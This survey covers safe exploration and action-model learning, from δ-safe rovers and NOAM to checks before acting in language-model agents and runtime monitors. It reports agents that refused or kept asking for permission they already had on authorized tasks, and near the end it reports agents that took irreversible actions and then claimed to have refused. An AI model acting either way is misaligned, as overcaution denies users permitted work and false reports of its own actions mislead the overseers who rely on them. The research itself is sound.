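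An exploring agent has to act before its model is complete. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let it explore only if it is likely to be able to return. Someone might recall the agent at any moment, for example because fuel is running low. A way of exploring is δ-safe if the agent, once recalled, would get back to its starting point with a probability of at least δ.

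The agent doesn't know exactly how its actions work, so it considers many possible worlds and assigns a probability to each. Let π₀ be its plan for exploring, π_r its plan for returning, and *T* the time of the recall. The condition is that some π_r exists for which

E over worlds [probability of reaching home with π_r from the state at time *T*] ≥ δ

where the agent got to that state by following π₀. Two simpler definitions would allow dangerous plans.

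The first requires only that each possible world contain some way back. Suppose two tracks lead out of a valley, and the agent knows that one will collapse under any vehicle but not which one. A safe track certainly exists, but the agent has only a 50 percent chance of choosing it. A single return plan must therefore work in enough of the possible worlds.

The second averages the worlds into a single model. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt to pass has a 50% chance of success, so at least one of ten attempts would almost certainly succeed. With the real gate, if the first attempt fails, so will the other nine. An agent with a learned model can easily make this mistake if it treats its own uncertainty about a rule as randomness in the world.

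Deciding whether any δ-safe plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They plan with the averaged model but subtract a penalty for each uncertain step. If a step either always works or never does, and the agent thinks it works with probability *p*, the penalty is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.5 for the gate and about 0.04 for a step that the agent is 98 percent sure of. They found that the penalty is twice as large as necessary, so the agent may miss some safe routes.

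They tested the method in a simulation of a rover on Mars, using real elevation data for an area of 2 by 1 kilometers. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The second column shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as a reduction in entropy:

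| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The rover without a safety rule learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A 98 percent requirement based on the plain average did no better. A 100 percent requirement made safe exploration impossible. On randomly generated maps too, explorers with the safety rule uncovered more of the terrain than those without it.

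The 98 percent requirement applies to each plan separately, not to the whole journey. The program makes a new plan after every step and treats the rover's current position as the new home, so the risks can add up over thousands of steps.

A guaranteed return is also not enough if the route is dangerous. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compares several explorers on a smaller piece of Martian terrain. One avoided unsafe steps without ensuring that it could return, and soon had no safe path to its next target. Another considered only whether it could return, but its model treated every state as reachable, so this requirement did not keep it off unsafe ground. The method that required both safe steps and the ability to return explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area.

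These methods work for rovers because a rover can see a slope before driving down it. Moldovan and Abbeel stress that an agent must be able to learn about an action before trying it. A learner that can only find out what a button does by pressing it faces the "Heaven or Hell" problem again. The guarantee also holds only if the agent's initial probabilities are reasonable. If they rule out loose sand, the calculated chance of return will be too high wherever there is loose sand.

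### Comparing the cost of refusals and mistakes

Whether a guarantee is worth its refusals depends on how likely an irrecoverable mistake is and how much it costs. A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose a task has a solution, and that a plan from the safe learner always works. The optimistic agent makes at most one error per task. The calculation uses these quantities:

- *B* is the value of reaching the goal.
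- *u* is the probability that the safe learner finds no plan.
- *p* is the probability that the optimistic agent makes an error.
- *q* is the probability that such an error is irrecoverable. The agent then loses the goal and a further amount, *C*.
- *r* is the cost of recovering from any other error.

The safe learner loses *uB* on average through refusals. The optimistic agent loses *pq*(*B* + *C*) through irrecoverable errors and *p*(1 − *q*)*r* through the others. The guarantee is therefore better when

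*pq*(*B* + *C*) + *p*(1 − *q*)*r* > *uB*

which is the same as

*q* > (*uB* − *pr*) / (*p*(*B* + *C* − *r*))

With the invented values *B* = 100, *u* = 0.3, *p* = 0.4, *C* = 1,000 and *r* = 5, the threshold is 28/438, or about 6.4 percent. In 1,000 tasks, the safe learner would refuse 300 and lose 30,000. At the threshold, the optimistic agent would make 400 errors. It would lose about 28,000 to the roughly 26 irrecoverable errors and about 1,900 to recovering from the rest.

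The threshold depends heavily on *C*. With the other values unchanged, it is:

| Further loss, *C* | The guarantee is better if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 74% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.07% |

The threshold also depends on how many tasks the safe learner refuses. In the elevators domain, SAM's model solved only 10 percent of the test problems. With *u* = 0.9 and *C* = 1,000, the threshold rises to 20 percent. If the safe learner refused only 2 percent of tasks, it would lose no more from refusals than the optimistic agent loses from recoveries, and the guarantee would be better at any *q* above zero.

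### From simulators to software agents

In a simulator that someone can reset, *q* and *C* are both practically zero. With the values above, the optimistic agent loses 2 per task and the safe learner loses 30, so learning from mistakes is better. Most experiments with such learners, including the simulations by Jewett and colleagues, take place in this setting.

For a warehouse robot, the better choice between recovery and a guarantee may differ from one action to the next. A robot that drives to the wrong shelf can drive back, but it can't repair a pallet of glass it has dropped. If 1 percent of driving errors and 10 percent of lifting errors could not be undone, then at a threshold of 6.4 percent, recovery would be better for driving and a guarantee would be better for lifting. The operator can also change these figures, for example by having the robot practice with empty boxes.

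With medical devices, *C* can be so large that the guarantee is the better choice even when *q* is tiny. But the guarantee depends on assumptions that a human body may not meet. Suppose *C* = 100,000 and one in 1,000 of the supposedly safe plans causes irrecoverable harm. If the planner finds plans for 70 percent of tasks, the average loss from these failures is about 70 per task, more than twice the loss from refusals. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a doctor supervise AI surgeons and take over in difficult cases, but this helps only if the system recognizes such a case before it acts.

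Software agents can often undo their actions, but a few common ones are permanent. An agent can restore a file from the trash until someone empties it, but not after deleting the only copy outright. Once a recipient has read a message, the agent can't take it back. Designers can lower *q* by keeping old versions of files or by holding outgoing messages for a few minutes. Reversibility tests already have a use in cloud management, where they can confirm that a system operation can be undone or warn the user that it is permanent.

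### When refusing or waiting is also dangerous

So far, the only loss from a refusal has been the value of the goal. But doing nothing can also cause harm. If the nano-robots that Stern and Juba describe find no plan, the patient's disease remains untreated. Suppose the untreated disease causes a further loss of 1,000. Reaching the goal is then worth 1,100 instead of 100. If *C*, the harm that the treatment might cause, is 1,000, the threshold for *q* rises from 6.4 to about 39 percent. A treatment with a substantial risk of irrecoverable error may then be better than a learner that refuses 30 percent of patients.

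Replanning also takes time, and an error that the agent could have corrected becomes irrecoverable if the new plan comes too late. Suppose only 2 percent of errors are irrecoverable from the start, but the agent fails to find a new plan in time for 5 percent of the others. The effective *q* is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 6.9 percent, which is high enough to make the guarantee the better choice in the original example.

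A rover on Mars can stand still while it computes, so a few seconds per step do no harm, but other machines can't simply stop. *Physical AI* notes that a moving vehicle may need to slow down in a controlled way, and that a robot arm may have to keep supporting its load. An agent that may run out of time therefore needs a fallback action ready before it starts, and that action has to work even if the rest of the model is wrong.

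## Agents that combine guarantees with recovery

An agent can learn a safe model and an optimistic one from the same experience and ask the planner for a plan with each. It can then choose between a guarantee and a gamble for each problem:

| Plan with the safe model? | Plan with the optimistic model? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The safe model's plan will work |
| No | No | No plan exists |
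| No | Yes | The optimistic plan may work or fail |

The first two conclusions depend on the assumptions behind the models and require the planner to search until it has an answer. If the planner runs out of time, the agent still doesn't know whether a plan exists.

### Narrowing the gap between the two models

Aineto and Scala's *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* describes VSLAM, a program that updates both the safe model and the optimistic one. For each action, the safe model uses the longest list of preconditions that fits the evidence, and the optimistic model uses the shortest. The version space consists of these two lists and every list between them. VSLAM can shorten the longest list after an action succeeds and lengthen the shortest after one fails.

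After the two attempts at Pickup(B) described earlier, the long list is "truck at B, package at B", and the short list is "truck at B". The agent hasn't yet learned whether the pickup works when the truck is at B but the package isn't. If it tries the pickup in that situation and fails, the two lists become identical, which shows that the agent has learned the precondition exactly.

Keeping both lists can also expose a broken assumption. Suppose the gripper slips and the pickup fails while the truck and the package are both at B. The long list implied that the pickup had to work, so no list of preconditions fits all the evidence, and the version space is empty. Either the data contain an error or the action can't be expressed in the model's language, but the agent can't determine which. SAM learns only from successes, so it would not detect the contradiction.

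Aineto and Scala tested how well each model distinguished possible actions from impossible ones in four planning domains. The optimistic model generally did better early on, and the safe model overtook it after more demonstrations. The safe model did relatively well in Blocks, where failed attempts far outnumbered successes, and the optimistic model did relatively well in Miconic and Satellite, where the numbers were closer. These scores apply to single actions, so they don't show how many problems an agent would solve with either model.

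### NOAM: a safe plan first, then a gamble

In 2026, Mordoch and colleagues presented NOAM, an agent that uses both models to solve problems while it learns. It handles quantities such as fuel as well as true-or-false facts. For each new problem, it works as follows:

1. It looks for a plan with the safe model. If it finds one, it carries out the plan and moves on to the next problem.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a plan with the optimistic model and carries that out.
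3. If it finds no plan, or if the plan fails, it explores. It prefers actions whose applicability it can't yet predict, and picks at random if there are none.
4. It updates both models with the successes and failures it has recorded.

Suppose the truck has driven successfully with between 4 and 10 liters of fuel and has failed with 1 liter. The safe model allows a drive only with 4 to 10 liters. The optimistic model sets the lower limit at 2.5 liters, halfway between the failure and the nearest success. NOAM will not try a drive with half a liter, because 1 liter was too little and it assumes that the working range has no gaps.

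If a drive actually needs 2 liters, NOAM's optimistic model wrongly forbids driving with 2.2 liters. The model therefore doesn't fully meet the definition, and a plan may exist even when the model yields none. In the tests, it allowed 83 to 100 percent of the applicable actions, depending on the domain.

Mordoch and colleagues tested NOAM on nine domains with 100 problems each. The agent learned from 80 problems, and the researchers then tested each of its two models separately on the other 20. They repeated this five times with different splits. The table gives average percentages of the test problems:

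| Domain | Safe: solved | Safe: no plan | Safe: out of time | Optimistic: solved | Optimistic: plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 97 | 3 | 0 | 97 | 3 |
| Depots | 71 | 2 | 27 | 94 | 1 |
| Driverlog | 53 | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Farmland | 95 | 1 | 0 | 91 | 5 |
| Pogo | 81 | 17 | 2 | 24 | 76 |
| Rovers | 50 | 46 | 4 | 88 | 0 |
| Sailing | 71 | 0 | 29 | 63 | 17 |
| Satellite | 24 | 15 | 61 | 71 | 2 |
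| Sword | 96 | 4 | 0 | 93 | 7 |

On average, the safe model solved 71 percent of the problems and the optimistic model solved 80 percent, but the optimistic model's plans failed on 12 percent of the problems. Most of those failures came from Pogo, a crafting task from the video game Minecraft. Planning with the safe model timed out on about two thirds of the problems it left unsolved. Long lists of learned conditions can slow planning, so a cautious agent may miss solutions that its model allows.

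Sword, another Minecraft task, shows how the safe model avoids wrong predictions. Crafting sticks adds four to the player's supply, but during training the player always had none beforehand, so both models learned that crafting sets the number to four. The safe model also required the player to have no sticks before crafting, so its prediction was always right. The optimistic model lacked this requirement and predicted the wrong number whenever the player already had some.

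During training, NOAM solved 80 percent of its problems on average. A version that used only the optimistic model and explored in the same way solved 75 percent, but it did better than NOAM in Rovers (66 to 56 percent) and Satellite (44 to 40 percent). Mordoch and colleagues explain that the agent can learn from trying a plan that might fail, but not from a safe plan like those made with SAM. Always taking the guaranteed plan can therefore slow learning.

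NOAM's guarantee covers only the plans from its first step, so the agent as a whole is not safe. In the second step it carries out plans that may fail, and while exploring it may make up to 50,000 failed attempts on one problem. Mordoch and colleagues assume that a failed action changes nothing, but even then an exploratory action can succeed and take the agent into a dead end.

### Gambling only where there is a way back

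An agent that faces irreversible actions needs a stricter rule. It still uses a guaranteed plan if it has one. Otherwise, it tries an uncertain action only if every possible result leaves it with a guaranteed way back. If no action qualifies, it asks for help or refuses. Under this rule, the truck could try the doubtful pickup at B if a failed pickup does no harm, but not an untested descent to C.

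Because of the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the rule is useful only if the agent has some reason to expect an untried action to resemble actions it already knows.

No published agent appears to apply the full rule to learned preconditions and effects, but reinforcement learning researchers have built similar agents. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) presents ASE, an agent that computes an optimistic route to its goal but follows it only after establishing that every step is safe and has a way back. Until then, it practices similar actions within an area already established as safe. The paper compares ASE to a tightrope walker who practices on a low rope before crossing between two towers.

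The experiments tested ASE in a grid world with islands surrounded by dangerous cells and in a platform game. MBIE, an optimistic learner that revises its policy as it gathers data, entered an average of 85 unsafe states in the grid world and 83 in the game. Two other learners without safety rules entered 5,016 and 915 in the grid world. ASE and the safe versions of the other learners entered none.

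The designers had to give ASE a safe starting area, a measure of similarity between actions, and a list of immediately dangerous actions. ASE also needs the lowest probability that any possible outcome can have. If that is 10 percent, 29 trials without a particular outcome rule it out with about 95 percent confidence. Ruling out an accident that happens once in 500 attempts with the same confidence would take about 1,500 trials.

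*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) uses physical distance as the measure of similarity. It describes a rover that measures how safe the ground is as it drives. If one spot is at least 10 units above the safety threshold, and safety changes by at most 2 units per meter, all the ground within 5 meters must be safe. The rover drives only on ground that it has certified this way and can return from. It takes measurements where the certified area borders ground that might be safe. On simulated grids and real Martian terrain data, it found nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier method and never entered an unsafe one. But its designers specified in advance where each movement leads and how much safety can change per meter.

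*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an agent that relies on a fallback policy rather than on being able to go back. It starts with a cautious policy that its designers already know to be safe. Before each exploratory action, it adds the cost of the run so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the budget is 25 and the agent has used 10, an estimate of 12 brings the total to 22, so it explores. An estimate of 16 brings the total to 26, so it switches to the cautious policy. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget throughout learning, and they tested SOOPER in simulation and on real hardware. A budget for expected cost still permits some harm, so to rule out even a single catastrophe, designers would have to assign it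 a high enough cost.

When an agent has no way back and no fallback, it can ask a mentor before it acts, as Plaut and colleagues propose. The agents in *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) learn to avoid irreversible states, but they ask for help only after entering one. Asking afterwards works when a robot has pushed an object off a table and a person can put it back. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) considers an agent that has no mentor and can only act or do nothing. If every situation is far from anything the agent knows, it has no safe way to find out where acting would be beneficial.

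### When a language model judges that a step is ready

Language-model agents usually have neither a safe model nor an optimistic one, but they can still check preconditions before acting. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (VBL; Liu, Kang and colleagues, October 2026) adds such checks to ReAct. The agent keeps a stack of goals, with the whole task at the bottom and the current goal on top. The language model that chooses the actions also judges whether the current goal serves the task and whether the agent can achieve it now. It makes these judgments when a goal becomes current, after a failure, and after an important change in the state.

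If a prerequisite is missing, the agent puts it on the stack as a new goal. After two failures in a row, the model diagnoses the cause, and the agent adds a missing prerequisite, tries again, or drops the goal and returns to the one below it. In one example, the task is to settle the cost of a dinner through a payment app, and the first request fails because the agent hasn't logged in. VBL makes logging in the next goal and then completes the payments, while plain ReAct keeps sending bad requests until it runs out of steps.

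Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on computer tasks (AppWorld), household tasks (ALFWorld) and science experiments (ScienceWorld), all simulated. The table gives success rates in percent, first with ReAct and then with VBL:

| Model | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.3 → 35.7 | 8.6 → 30.7 | 81.3 → 87.3 | 33.2 → 47.4 |
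| GPT-4o | 48.8 → 50.0 | 30.2 → 31.7 | 85.1 → 94.8 | 50.7 → 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.1 → 66.1 | 56.1 → 60.0 | 84.3 → 94.8 | 57.8 → 71.6 |

The gain was largest for the small Qwen model on the hardest tasks. For GPT-4o, it was only 8 of the 585 AppWorld tasks. On the challenge tasks, VBL doubled the number of tokens Qwen processed per attempt, from 223,000 to 449,000. But Qwen solved so many more tasks with VBL that the number of tokens per solved task fell by 44 percent. On ScienceWorld, tokens per solved task rose by 71 percent.

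VBL needs both the check before acting and the diagnosis afterward. Without the check, Qwen's success rate on ALFWorld fell to 76 percent, and without the diagnosis, GPT-4o's rate on the normal AppWorld tasks fell to 39 percent. Both rates are lower than the same model's with plain ReAct.

Backtracking in VBL changes the agent's goals but doesn't undo its actions, so returning to an earlier goal doesn't recover money paid to the wrong person. Preventing that mistake depends on the check before the payment, which is only the language model's judgment and has no bound on how often it is wrong. By contrast, a step that a safe action model allows is proven to work under stated assumptions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same distinction in safety engineering, treating what foundation models generate as "proposals rather than assurance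 evidence". A language model can usefully propose that the agent log in first, but its judgment that a payment is ready doesn't prove that it is.

### Pausing when a step is not justified

Even an agent that could recognize a doubtful step may have little reason to stop. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that training and benchmarks reward agents for going ahead. An agent that guesses a missing account number and happens to be right gets full credit, while one that asks may run out of steps and get none. They propose that agents practice informed abstention, which means blocking the next action, naming what is missing and taking a specific step to resolve it:

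| What is missing | Example | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The user wants to give Sarah a bonus but names no amount | Asks for the amount |
| Confirmation of the current state | A server doesn't report whether a change worked | Makes a limited check, then hands over to a person if the doubt remains |
| Permission | The next step would delete a database | States exactly what it will delete and asks for approval |

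They tested the idea on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and server administration. In 120 of them something was missing, and in the other 24 the user had supplied everything and given permission. Seven language models worked without special instructions, with an instruction to be careful, and with a separate program that checked each action before it ran. The table shows four of the models. The first number in each cell is the percentage of hazardous tasks in which the agent stopped, and the second is the percentage of authorized tasks it completed:

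| Model | No instruction | Instruction only | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 / 79 | 83 / 4 | 90 / 92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68 / 71 | 78 / 79 | 90 / 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 29 | 76 / 8 | 90 / 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 92 | 63 / 83 | 88 / 75 |

With the instruction alone, GPT-4o completed only 1 of the 24 authorized tasks, because it kept asking for permission it already had. With the separate check, all seven models stopped in 87.5 to 91 percent of the hazardous tasks and completed 75 to 92 percent of the authorized ones. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the common ceiling to tasks in which the model refused without calling a tool, so the check never ran.

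The evidence is preliminary. The check looks for the same three gaps that the tasks contain, so the tests don't show how it would handle other kinds of hazards. Its parts also differ in reliability. A program can determine with certainty whether a required field is empty, but the check again relies on a language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the user has given permission.

The agent also has to pause before it takes an irreversible action. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, reports cases in which agents took such an action and then claimed to have refused the task.

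An agent with both a safe and an optimistic model could ask precise questions, because the preconditions on which the two models disagree are exactly the ones it is unsure about. After SAM's first trajectory, for example, the agent could ask whether the truck can leave A when the package isn't at B. If the answer is yes, the agent could remove the unnecessary precondition without seeing a second demonstration or trying an action that might fail.

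### Why a guaranteed plan still needs a monitor

A plan from a safe model can fail only if an assumption behind the guarantee is false. The agent can't prove those assumptions from its logs, but it can watch for signs that they no longer hold. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) applies this reasoning to physical systems such as cars. A proof that a car will not collide applies to the real car only while the car behaves as the proof assumes, so a fallback controller takes over when a monitor detects a difference.

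When a safe model makes a wrong prediction, an assumption or a sensor has failed, whereas an ordinary learned model may only need correcting. Any other plan made with the safe model could then fail too, and the agent should treat it as unguaranteed until it knows what went wrong.

This kind of monitor has to watch more than the facts that the plan needs. When a second truck arrives at A, a monitor based on goal regression rightly ignores it, because the delivery can continue. But the guarantee depends on no one else changing the world. The arrival shows that someone is, and their next change might affect the package.

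Comparing predictions with results can reveal a broken assumption too late. In the example of the loading ramp that must be dry, the first sign of trouble may be a dropped package. It is better to monitor the assumption itself, in this case with a rain sensor. In an example from *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016), engineers verify a system for surroundings where a certain quantity stays below 0.2. If the monitor finds that the quantity can reach 0.25, the system enters a safe state without waiting for an accident.

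Designers can't monitor every assumption, and some alarms matter more than others. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) splits a guarantee's assumptions into parts that a program can check separately. It also gives a condition under which an alarm is informative. Suppose the system stays safe in at most a share *e*₁ of the cases where its model is wrong, and the model remains right in at most a share *e*₂ of the cases where the assumptions fail. The chance that the system is still safe after an assumption fails is then at most *e*₁ + *e*₂. If these shares are 5 and 10 percent, the system would be unsafe in at least 85 percent of violations. It would stay safe much more often after a second truck arrives, so that alarm might justify a closer look but not an emergency stop.

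### No direct test of one strategy against the other

No published experiment appears to compare a safe learner with an agent that monitors and replans on the same planning tasks. Mordoch and colleagues write that NOAM has no natural baseline, so they compared its two models with each other. In that comparison, an optimistic plan with one inapplicable action counted as a failure. An agent that could replan might have solved some of the 76 percent of Pogo problems that failed this way. The tests of SAM and OffLAM had the same limitation.

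The grid world of Roderick and colleagues comes closer in one respect, because MBIE could revise its policy after a mistake and the researchers counted how often each agent entered a dangerous state. But none of these agents learned preconditions and effects or repaired a plan, and ASE started with knowledge that a planner learning from logs would not have.

To test this directly, researchers could give both agents the same logs and the same problems, including some with dead ends. They would count each agent's refusals, the failures it recovered from and those it did not. They could then replace the invented values in the earlier comparison with measured ones.
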